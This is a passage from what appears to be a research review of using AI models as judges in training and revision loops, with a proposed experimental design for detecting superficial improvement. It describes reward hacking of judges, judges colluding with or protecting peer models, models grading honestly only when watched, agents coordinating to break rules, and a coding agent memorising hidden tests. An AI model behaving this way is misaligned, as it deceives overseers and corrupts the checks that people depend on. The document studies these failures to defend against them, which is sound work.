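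Training on these judges' scores did little to improve the revisers' mathematics. On new problems, no pairing gained more than 4 percentage points in accuracy on average, and with OLMo 2 1B as the judge, the smaller reviser's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Training on the true answers raised the larger reviser's accuracy by 5.4 points and the smaller one's by 2.2. The 2.2-point gain could be due to chance, so the judges may not be the only reason the smaller reviser failed to improve.

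A rubric limits the judge's discretion but doesn't remove the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen models on medical and scientific questions with OpenAI models as judges. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met, and counted a criterion as wrongly credited if a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected it. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share wrongly credited rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

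The stronger judge still rewarded worse answers, because the rubric was incomplete. The panel preferred the trained medical model's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include, and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A judge that applied this rubric perfectly would have rewarded these answers too, so replacing the judge would not have fixed the problem.

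### A second model judge can miss the same fault

Researchers often check for exploitation with a second judge that plays no part in training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, a stronger judge from another family scores the same answers every 20 training steps, though the paper notes that this judge isn't ground truth either.

Such a check failed badly in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. One Llama reviser, trained on a Qwen3 4B judge that reasons before it scores, learned a trick that won high scores without doing what the user had asked. The researchers read about 100 of its outputs, and all of them used the trick. The reviser's scores from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, also rose, and gpt-oss-120b still missed the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to target it. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred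 the reviser's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the reviser above Gemini 2.5.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On a fixed set of answers, the 4B judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b about as well as a 14B judge that didn't reason (0.86 versus 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet training on the 14B judge's scores produced exploits that gpt-oss-120b caught, while training on the 4B judge's scores produced one that gpt-oss-120b rewarded.

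The trick may have worked on several judges partly because the judges were related to one another. The reasoning judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When the team trained similar judges without that reasoning, revisers trained against them no longer scored well with gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b. The reviser itself didn't need to be related to any of the judges it fooled.

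Zhou measured this kind of transfer across families. A Qwen3 4B model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on its own preferences. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of its own answers that the model passed rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Five judges then graded the wrong answers it had given before and after training. The last column shows how much the odds of passing a wrong answer increased.

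| Judge | Relation to the reviser | Passed before | Passed after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Same model | 65% | 91% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Same family | 59% | 83% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | Same family | 57% | 77% | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Other family | 76% | 92% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Other family | 48% | 57% | 1.4 |

The Qwen judges' false acceptance rates rose by more percentage points than the others'. However, the Gemma judge accepted so many wrong answers before training that its rate had little room to rise. Its odds of accepting a wrong answer rose as much as Qwen3 8B's and more than Qwen3 14B's, so the table gives no clear evidence of a family effect. A panel with one judge from each family, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44%.

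There is better evidence that a judge related to the training judge understates the damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on medical rubrics, using a judge from ByteDance's Doubao family. DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked the model's answers before and after training, against criteria written by doctors and not used in training. The score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Scores from another Doubao judge also fell, but by less. On nearly half of the doctors' criteria, that judge passed the trained model's answer but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not, up from about a quarter before training.

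Even two judges from unrelated families can give opposite results. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared answers from before and after training, without using a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model's answers. In science, DeepSeek preferred them about 1% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 90% of the time. Either judge alone would have given a clear result in science, and at least one of those results is wrong. A held-out model judge can reveal a problem, but it isn't an outside measure in the sense used here, because its errors may overlap with those of the training judge.

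### When the reviser and the judge share weights

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied a model that marks its own answers during training. The model came from Cohere's Command R7B, and the task was to follow instructions that a program can check. Each round has five steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1 has already turned each prompt into a checklist of yes/no criteria. A request for three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel" becomes three items.
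2. The model writes several answers.
3. The same model judges every answer on every item, several times over. An item passes if enough of the votes are "yes".
4. An answer that passes every item earns the full reward. An answer that passes only some earns partial credit in proportion.
5. The update changes the weights that produce both the answers and the votes.

The problem arises in the fifth step, where the model can raise its average reward either by learning to include all three bullet points or by learning to vote "yes" on answers with two. Nothing in the objective favours the first change. The model may also find its own typical mistakes convincing from the start, which would make the second change easier.

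Without safeguards, accuracy on the IFEval benchmark fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues describe this as consistent with "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves nearly everything. The fall alone doesn't prove that the judge changed, since a reviser can also learn to fool a judge whose standards stay the same. One way to distinguish these causes is to save the original judge and have it mark answers from late in training. Zhou ran this check on the mathematics model, and the original judge's false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing.

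Dash and colleagues added three stabilisers. The model votes several times on each item, which reduces noise. It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels and, in some runs, on its own recent answers where the votes were clear. A penalty discourages "yes" votes on items when the answer failed the checklist as a whole.

| Judge during training | Steps | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9% |
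| The model itself, no stabilisers | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, labelled examples, 3 votes, strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| The model itself, with its recent answers added, 3 votes | 100 | 76.3% |
| The same with 8 votes | 100 | 77.0% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
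| The program that checks the instructions | 200 | 87.2% |

The stabilisers turned a loss into a small gain, at least early on. Those runs lasted 100 steps and the collapse took 400, so they don't show whether the stabilisers prevent the collapse or postpone it. The differences between the stabilised runs are also small. One percentage point on IFEval is about five prompts, and the team reported the best of several learning rates for each setting.

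The frozen copy started with the same blind spots as the reviser but could not become more permissive. Training on its scores for 200 steps neither helped nor did harm. Training on the two outside judges' scores produced large gains, but those judges were stronger as well as unrelated, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

### Rewarding agreement can make the judge useless

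Some methods also train the judge, and reward it when its verdicts agree with the reviser's work. In *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026), one model writes both solutions to science questions and the checks for them. A larger fixed model carries out the checks, and a solution's reward is the share of checks it passes.

He and colleagues explain why rewarding agreement alone would fail. If a check earns reward whenever solutions pass it, the safest check is one that every solution passes, such as whether the answer has the right format. Once all the checks are like this, every solution gets full marks. The average reward looks excellent, but the reviser can no longer learn from it which solutions are better.

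Adding more checks doesn't help much if they tend to be wrong together. If the errors of *M* checks have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (*M* − 1)ρ)/*M* times that of a single check. With 16 checks and ρ = 0.36, the variance is 40% of a single check's, about the same as averaging two or three independent checks.

To avoid this, *Sci-CoE* starts with a small set of questions with known answers. A check earns reward only if it passes all the correct solutions, and it earns more for each wrong one it rejects. The model then trains on unlabelled questions, where the reward also favours varied checks. Without the labelled stage, the model did much worse, and on several benchmarks it fell below its starting point. The full method's gains were modest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, one 8B model went from 61.6% to 65.7%, or eight more correct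 answers.

Known answers don't prevent every degenerate solution. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained one model to write programs and to score them in pairs, using real test results to reward both roles. They identified two ways for this to go wrong:

- The judge can give every program a middling score. It is then never badly wrong, so it keeps collecting some reward without distinguishing good programs from bad ones. Singh and colleagues prevented this by rewarding only scores close to the truth.
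- The reviser can write empty programs. These are easy to mark as failures, so the shared model earns its reward for judging. The remedy was to train the judge only on pairs with at least one working program.

Singh and colleagues describe both cases as collusion between the generator and verifier. The second isn't collusion by the definition used here, because the judge correctly reports that an empty program fails. The fault lies in the reward, which the pair can earn by making judgment easy.

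### A few known answers can stabilise training

Self-judging can work well for a while. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a Qwen3 4B model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the log probability that the judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. When the model was its own judge, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching that of a model trained on the true answers. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge worked about as well as letting the judge change with the model during training.

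With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The reasoning became formulaic and unrelated to the problem, but the judge kept approving it. Averaging the verdicts of four judges from different families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. In the shorter runs, accuracy had also begun to fall under two fixed judges from other families, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3.

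Rentschler and Roberts then showed the judge, but never the reviser, the correct answers to a random share of the training prompts. Accuracy remained stable when that share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

They suggest that the known answers anchor what the judge scores as correct. The form of the reward may also help explain why 1% was enough. Suppose the judge gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 99%. Their rewards differ by about 0.1. If the judge is shown the correct answer, it might give a wrong answer 0.1% and a right one 99%, and the rewards would then differ by 6.9. One such prompt could affect training as much as about 70 ordinary ones. Many versions of GRPO would remove most of this advantage by dividing each group's rewards by their spread, but Rentschler and Roberts left that step out. A developer who uses the standard version shouldn't assume that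 1% will be enough.

The judge can also produce its own reference answer by solving the problem before it considers the reviser's answer. In Zhou's experiments, this lowered the false acceptance rate from 72% to 1%. When the method was used as a training reward, the rate stayed at zero. Such a judge passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it must be able to solve the task. The answers must also be easy to compare, so the method has no obvious equivalent for essays.

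### Predict which mistakes training will exploit

A judge may have many weaknesses that training never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that a weakness matters only if the reviser sometimes produces the kind of answer that triggers it. They multiply two rates, both measured before training, to get what they call exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly passes.

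The researchers tested this with 14 known types of empty or evasive answer to mathematics problems. A reviser with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 256 answers per step. In one pair of runs, the judge passed one type 61% of the time and another 90%, but the reviser produced the 61% type at least 3.6 times as often. The reviser learned to exploit that type first, as its higher exposure predicted.

The reviser exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest false acceptance rate in only 6. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the reviser would exploit it. A fine-tuned version of one judge was more accurate than the original (97.9% versus 93.3%), but the reviser exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original.

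Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. This may be because GRPO gives each passing answer a larger boost when fewer answers pass. If the judge passes a share *q* of a group of eight answers, each passing answer gets a boost of √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)). The boost is 1.9 when the judge passes 20% of the answers and 0.7 when it passes 64%. On hard problems, an answer that uses a trick is often one of the few to pass, so each success has a larger effect on the model.

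The evidence has limits. Natural examples of these patterns were so rare (19 in about 175,000 answers) that the team had to plant them in the reviser's earlier training. The study also covers only one small reviser and already known patterns. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more readily took over later.

Still, developers can use the method as a check before training. They can collect a few thousand of the reviser's answers, find the ones that the judge passes and an outside measure fails, and sort them by type. Training is likely to reinforce the most common types first. The check should use the hardest prompts. Developers should also repeat it during training, because the reviser's habits will change, and so will the mistakes that earn the highest scores.

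## Tell collusion apart from shared error

The judges in the training experiments seem to have passed bad answers because they mistook them for good ones. A judge that recognised bad answers and passed them anyway would produce the same scores. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the judge could see and whether anything besides the work affected its report.

### The supervisor who covers for the worker

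Economists have a standard account of this problem in human organisations. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a business with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. The owner sees only the report.

If the owner pays the supervisor a fixed wage, the supervisor has no reason to lie, and the owner can base the worker's pay on the report. Suppose the worker loses $10 for each faulty piece in the report, and the sample contains six. The worker could offer the supervisor $30 to report none, which would leave each of them $30 better off. Tirole shows that if the owner can't observe such side payments, the reports in this example become worthless, however much the owner would pay for honest ones. The owner does better if the supervisor's pay can depend on some later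 sign of true quality, such as customer complaints.

The same information gap exists with models, because the judge examines the work while the person running the loop sees only the verdict. An outside measure serves the same purpose as the customer complaints.

The side payment doesn't carry over to AI models, since they don't pay each other. A training reward for agreeing with the reviser could take its place, as could the judge's own preference about the outcome, such as keeping another model in service. The counterpart of a fixed wage is training that doesn't reward the judge for passing work, but that wouldn't remove a preference about the outcome.

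A supervisor can also collude by not looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes misreporting an inspection's result from agreeing not to inspect. A model judge reviewing a brief from a copy of itself might skip the cited pages, then report truthfully that it found no errors, so it is worth logging which pages and files the judge opened.

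Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000) shows that the possibility of collusion costs the owner nothing extra when the supervisor's report is "hard" information, usually meaning evidence the supervisor can withhold but not forge. The result depends on payment contracts, so it doesn't apply directly to models, but it suggests requiring checkable evidence for a pass as well as a fail. For example, a judge that must attach the output of a successful test can't approve a broken program just by leaving out the faults it found.

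### What a judge needs in order to collude

For a judge to collude with a reviser, three conditions have to hold:

- It can detect the fault, at least with the checks it normally runs.
- It has some reason to hide the fault.
- It can tell whose work it is judging, or it expects a copy of itself to make the same choice that it would.

The evidence on whether models can recognise their own work is mixed. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models judged whether a text was their own less accurately than a model that always answered "no", which would have been right 90% of the time. When they had to name which of ten models wrote a text, they did little better than chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies, some of which found recognition clearly above chance. One found that training can make a model very good at recognising its own work.

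A model may also respond differently to its own text without being able to identify it as its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models were less uncertain about each next token when reading their own text. The difference was roughly zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion, which is like having 10% to 33% fewer plausible next tokens. A judge that favours its own text only because it is familiar isn't colluding, though.

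A judge can often work out which model wrote the draft without recognising the writing. The instructions or a file name may reveal it, or the judge could reasonably guess that it is reviewing a copy of itself, since so many loops work that way.

### How copies could coordinate without a message

Tirole argues that long relationships help a supervisor and a worker maintain a secret arrangement. Copies of a model might collude without one. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that two people who can't communicate may still meet if one place and time stand out to both, such as the main railway station at noon. Copies share weights, so the same option is likely to stand out to each.

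Suppose a model chooses among three options with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Two copies choosing separately will pick the same option 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). If an unrelated model gives 80% to a different option and 10% to each of the others, it will match the first model only 17% of the time. In a revision loop, a reviser might skip a tedious check because it would accept the omission if it were the judge, and the actual judge might then accept it for the same reason.

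Two studies found behaviour related to collusion. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) found that all eight models tested sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect another model, especially one that had cooperated with them. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) found that copies of one model often coordinated to break a rule without first agreeing on a plan, and did so more in larger groups.

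Neither result comes from an ordinary revision loop. Tan and colleagues used a quiz game, and the abstract of *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports no revision loop and no comparison between related and unrelated models.

Tan and colleagues' data also show no extra agreement between different models from the same family. Two copies of the same model made the same choice 21% to 64% of the time, depending on the model. Averaging their figures for pairs of different models gives 10% for two sizes of Qwen3 and 19% for a Qwen3 model with Google's Gemma. If this held in revision loops, replacing a copy with a different-sized model from the same family could disrupt silent coordination, though the two models would still share many errors.

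### Why agreement and leniency prove little

Copies of a model can make the same honest mistakes as well as the same secret choices, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether they share a plan or a belief.

Leniency has innocent causes too, including persuasive explanations, familiar text and, when the judge shares the reviser's weights, training that makes it more permissive.

### Change what the judge is told, and keep the text the same

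The best test is to give the judge the same draft several times, each time in a new conversation, and vary only what it is told about the author and the effect of its verdict. The judge might be told that the author is a copy of itself or an unrelated model, and that a failing verdict will have no effect or will cause the developer to retire the author. Because the text stays the same, it can't explain a change in the verdicts.

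A separate test should check whether the judge can find the fault when its answer has no consequences. The tester should first ask the judge for any faults, as in the loop, and only then ask about the particular one. A judge that finds an outdated figure only when asked "Is this year out of date?" might miss it in a normal review.

Suppose the judge finds the fault in 100 drafts with nothing at stake. These invented figures show how many of those drafts it then passes:

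| Author, according to the instructions | A fail has no effect | A fail retires the author |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 10% | 14% |
| Copy of the judge | 12% | 40% |

The 10% may be due to chance, since a judge that finds a fault once can miss it the next time. The threat of retirement adds 4 percentage points for an unrelated model and 28 for a copy. The 24-point difference suggests that the judge is protecting its copy. With 100 drafts, chance could move that difference by up to about 15 points either way, so detecting a much smaller effect would require more drafts.

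In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran the half of this experiment that concerns consequences. They had three judges mark the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe while varying one sentence in the judges' instructions. The table shows the results for borderline responses to prompts that ask for harmful content. The last three columns give the change in percentage points.

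| Judge | Marked unsafe, no consequence | Low scores cause retraining | Low scores cause shutdown | High scores lead to wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |

Every consequence made the judges more lenient on these responses. Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of release to make them stricter, because a mistake would then reach millions of users. But a judge that favoured the model it was marking would also be lenient when release was at stake, since release is a reward. The shutdown results fit a protective motive less well, because a judge protecting the model should be most lenient when a low score means permanent shutdown, and none of the three judges was.

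The judges also became less likely to flag most of the clearly safe responses. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly marked 9.4% of them unsafe when there was no consequence and 5.5% when low scores meant shutdown. That looks more like a general shift towards "safe" than a decision to hide particular faults. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading the reasoning wouldn't have exposed the effect.

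The experiment didn't vary what the judges were told about the author, so it can't show whether they would favour a model more if told it was related to them. The best evidence on that point comes from Khullar and colleagues' study, where naming the author had only a weak effect.

### What each pattern would mean

| Does it find the fault with nothing at stake? | How do author and consequence affect the verdict? | Most likely explanation |
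|---|---|---|
| No | They don't | A shared blind spot, or a fault too hard for both models |
| Yes | They don't, and it fails the work | An honest judge here; any false acceptances in the loop have another cause, such as a shared conversation |
| Yes | They don't, and it passes the work | General leniency, or a rubric that doesn't cover the fault |
| Yes | It is easier on a copy, whatever the consequence | Favouritism towards the name, or collusion |
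| Yes | It is easier on every author when a fail does harm | Reluctance to cause harm, suggestive wording or collusion |
| Yes | It is easier mainly on a copy, and only when a fail would harm the copy | Collusion |
| No | It is easier on a copy or when a fail does harm | A guess that the wording influenced, or a judge that also hides what it can find |

When the reason for a verdict is unclear, it helps to ask the judge to list the faults it found as well. A judge that lists a fault but calls it minor has openly relaxed its standard, whereas one that omits a fault it reliably finds in other conditions is misreporting, which the definition of collusion requires.

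A judge told that "a low score will shut this model down" may raise its score because it reads the sentence as a hint that the user wants a high one, rather than to protect the model. Substituting an irrelevant sentence of similar length shows how much any added text changes the verdict. Reversing the consequence is more informative. If the instructions say that the developer will retire the reviser when the judge *passes* faulty work, a judge that is protecting the reviser should become stricter, while one that softens whenever retirement is mentioned will stay lenient.

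A judge that recognises its own writing may also disbelieve false labels. The test should therefore include drafts written by a copy of the judge and drafts written by unrelated models, and show each draft under both labels.

The hardest problem is a judge that suspects it is being tested. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models in the peer-preservation study graded accurately only when they believed people were monitoring them. Such a judge could show no effect in the main test. It could also claim to see no fault when nothing is at stake, which would make collusion look like a blind spot. Real drafts, the loop's usual format and undramatic consequences make the test less obvious, but the judge may still notice it.

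### A live risk, or ordinary bias?

Collusion is worth taking seriously partly because some of the behaviour looks deliberate. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the peer-preservation study with five of the original models and confirmed the main pattern. In 99% of the cases where one of these models, Kimi K2.5, misbehaved, it acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification, and a blind spot can't explain that. AI agents have also coordinated outside experiments. Tan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared software repository to organise an attack on Hugging Face.

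None of this requires loyalty among AI systems. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) suggests that models may imitate human loyalty from their training data, or treat deleting another model as a harm they were trained to avoid. In the replication, models protected an AI colleague about as much as they protected a human employee who would lose their job, which supports this kind of explanation. But kindness can still lead a judge to misreport, so this finding is stronger evidence against an alliance between models than against collusion.

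The evidence doesn't show that collusion rises steadily with capability either. In the replication, larger Qwen3.5 models generally protected their peers less, though not at every step up in size. Across 14 models, Tan and colleagues found no tendency for more capable ones to coordinate more. Neither result is fully reassuring, because larger models may be better at noticing tests. The replication lists this as one possible reason for its finding. Models also vary a great deal. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models decisions about shutdown. Some overrode the instructions, some refused on principle and some complied fully.

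Ordinary bias explains the results from revision loops so far better than collusion does. Blind spots, familiar text and shared conversations can account for them, and none of the loop studies shows a judge concealing a fault to protect the reviser. But no study seems to have varied both the author and the consequences of the verdict in a revision loop, so the lack of evidence for collusion is only weak evidence against it.

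### Why the cause matters if the harm is the same

The distinction between collusion and shared error arguably matters little to the person who receives the faulty work. In one of Khullar and colleagues' tests, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code appeared as its own earlier work. The researchers doubt that this bias has the same causes as collusion, but point out that the consequences are similar.

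Shared error and collusion still need different remedies. A more accurate judge has fewer blind spots, but accuracy doesn't help if the judge sees the fault and hides it. In that case, removing the author's name and the consequences from the judge's instructions may help, though this won't reveal faults the judge can't see.

The cause also determines how far you can trust a spot check. Suppose a person checks 200 of 4,000 verdicts, chosen at random, and finds that 10% are false acceptances. If the cause is a blind spot, the rate among the other 3,800 should be about the same. If the judge colludes and can tell which verdicts the person will check, the rate among the others could be much higher. The person can prevent this by choosing the sample only after the judge has given all its verdicts.

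## Design an experiment that separates real from superficial improvement

An experiment can distinguish between the explanations for a rising score by changing only one part of the loop at a time, because each explanation predicts a different result. It must also measure quality without the judge. The procedure has seven steps, and a team can run most of them on a loop it already uses.

### Step 1: Choose tasks with an outside measure

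The best tasks are those where a program or a public record can show whether the work is right, such as programming or writing briefs whose figures can be traced to a source. *SpecBench* is a good model, with 30 programming tasks that range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Each task has a written specification, tests that the coding agent can run as often as it likes, and further tests that it never sees. Each also has a reference program that passes every test, so a failure can't be due to an impossible test.

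The tasks should be hard enough that many drafts fail. If 40% of drafts fail the outside measure, collecting 500 faulty ones takes 1,250 drafts. The experiment should also keep the correct drafts, to check how often the judge rejects good work.

The judge should do every task itself, in a separate conversation, before it sees any drafts. Its answers will show which mistakes it makes on its own.

### Step 2: Fix the rubric and the judge

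Small changes in a rubric's wording can change verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had four judges mark records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe under a written policy. They then reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning was the same. Moving the exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the start changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, beyond the changes that occur when the same prompt is run twice.

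Without the baseline from identical reruns, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable of the four judges. Its verdicts changed in 6.8% of those reruns, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. After subtracting this, Weng and colleagues found that rewording changed only another 1.1% of its verdicts, which could be chance.

Making the policy more lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The paper's figures show that judges respond much more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although the paper concludes that the two responses are comparable. With a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than simple reruns, which changed 6.3%.

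Random changes like these mostly cancel out in an average, but they can cause a loop that stops as soon as a draft passes to accept a faulty one. If a faulty draft has a 6% chance of passing each round and the fault is never fixed, it has a 27% chance of passing at least once in five rounds.

The judge's version should also stay the same throughout the experiment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that successive versions of the same models gave to research proposals. After an update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the proposals got the same score, and 59% of the top-rated group changed. The older version was already inconsistent, though, and the update added only about 14 percentage points to the turnover from rescoring with the same version.

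The experimenter should fix the rubric, the judge's version and its settings before the first run, and have the judge score a sample of unchanged drafts three times. Weng and colleagues propose a "judge card" for publishing this information. The card's separate figures are more useful than its overall score, since the researchers chose the score's weights themselves.

### Step 3: Keep some requirements hidden from both models

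The experimenter writes more checks than the loop needs and randomly chooses which ones go into the judge's rubric. Neither model is given the rest until the loop has finished. If the work really improved, scores on the hidden checks should rise along with scores on the visible ones.

The hidden checks must follow from the task the reviser was given. In *SpecBench*'s database task, the visible tests cover each type of query separately, while the hidden ones combine several types in one query. The agent's specification includes the fact that users will combine them, so a correct program should pass both sets.

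Coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how it searched for solutions. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap.

*SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking. Some of it is probably ordinary difficulty, because a query that combines three features is harder than three simple ones, and weaker models had larger gaps. Choosing the hidden checks at random avoids this problem, since they will be about as hard as the visible ones on average. Comparing the gap in the first draft with that in the last also helps, because the revisions can't have caused a gap that was there from the start.

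Hiding the rubric from the reviser alone is a weaker safeguard than hiding it from the judge too, because the judge's feedback can pass the requirements on. In *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), for example, the reviser never saw the rubric, but it saw the question, the answer and feedback from a judge that had read the rubric.

Something other than the loop's judge should mark the hidden checks, preferably something unrelated to it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores on the doctors' criteria fell by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, but by only 8.2 points when the judge was related to the training judge.

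### Step 4: Plant known defects

The experimenter should take drafts that pass the outside measure, insert one defect into a copy of each, and show the judge the faulty and clean versions in separate conversations. A person or a model from a third family should create the defects, so that they don't reflect the habits of either family under test.

*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, counts a defect as caught only when the judge flags the faulty step and does not flag the clean version of it. Otherwise, a judge that objects to everything would get a perfect score. By this standard, its four judges caught at most about a third of the conceptual defects.

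The defects should vary in size. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model checked 24 models that predict medical outcomes for planted flaws, three times each, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three misses involved the same flaw, a risk factor whose effect the researchers had reversed. That factor had the smallest effect of all those reversed. Because most of the flaws were large, the 96% is weak evidence that the language model can find subtle ones.

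The three runs on each model always agreed, so the study had 24 independent results, not 72. With 24 results, the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%.

Some defects disrupt a text in several ways at once, so they need a control. In *CSWBench*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested judges on Chinese stories that include some English. Swapping eight pairs of English passages within each story lowered the judges' average score from 3.70 to 2.90 out of 5. Swapping eight pairs of Chinese passages lowered it to 3.14. So most of the drop came from shuffling the text, and only about 0.24 points came from misplacing the English.

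Experimenters who plant defects in a draft know what the judge should find, but the judge may have more trouble spotting mistakes that its own model family makes naturally. The test therefore also needs drafts with natural mistakes.

### Step 5: Cross two revisers with two judges

Choose models A and B from different families, ideally with similar ability at the task, and use each as both reviser and judge. This serves two separate tests:

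- **Stored drafts.** Both judges mark the same faulty drafts from both revisers. Comparing two judges on the same drafts, as in the earlier test for leniency, shows whether each is easier on its own family.
- **Live loops.** Each reviser improves its own drafts once with judge A and once with judge B. Both loops start from the same drafts and run for the same number of rounds.

The live loops can't replace the stored drafts, because a judge's feedback changes what the reviser writes next. By the second round, the two judges are marking different texts. When the loops have finished, both judges should mark all the final drafts in new conversations.

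The tests of wording, conversation history and stakes can also use the stored drafts. Changing one factor at a time is enough, and it avoids the 32 cells needed to test every combination of two revisers, two judges and three further factors.

### Step 6: Add a placebo revision

A placebo revision changes a draft's wording but not its substance. The experiment runs it for as many rounds as the real loop, and also has the judge rescore some unchanged drafts. If the score rises as much with the placebo as with real revision, the rise is no evidence that the feedback improved the substance.

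*Review Arcade* (2026) tested a loop in which a model revised research papers in response to AI reviews but could make only superficial edits. After ten rounds, scores had risen for 36% of the papers, stayed the same for 42% and fallen for 22%. Superficial editing helped on balance, but the falls suggest that some of the rises were also due to chance.

It is hard to write a good placebo edit, one that changes a claim's wording but not its meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim starts to go beyond its evidence. Some edits made a claim broader or more certain, for example by deleting "may", while the placebo edits were meant to preserve its meaning. Three people compared the original and edited sentences without knowing which had been edited, and only 96 of the 190 placebos passed.

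Padding caused much of the trouble, because phrases such as "as is well known" look like filler but add a claim. In an early batch, most annotators saw a change of meaning in 67% of the padded sentences. Changing the instructions to the model that wrote the sentences didn't help, but a program that screened for such phrases reduced the figure to 11%. Chen and colleagues still left out the padded sentences, because the annotators disagreed about them too often.

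The same problem affects some published tests. *VoirDire* (2026) tested ten judges on existing rewrites that added formatting or references. It notes that these rewrites can also rephrase or expand the answer. When they do, a higher score may be partly deserved.

Placebos are most informative alongside real changes. The seven judges in Chen and colleagues' study kept their verdict on 94.5% of the placebos, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of those edits.

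A placebo also gives a sense of scale. Before training their medical model, the *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* team edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rubric score changed:

| Edit | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Deleting the most important advice changed the score no more than paraphrasing did, so revising to raise this score would do almost nothing to preserve that advice.

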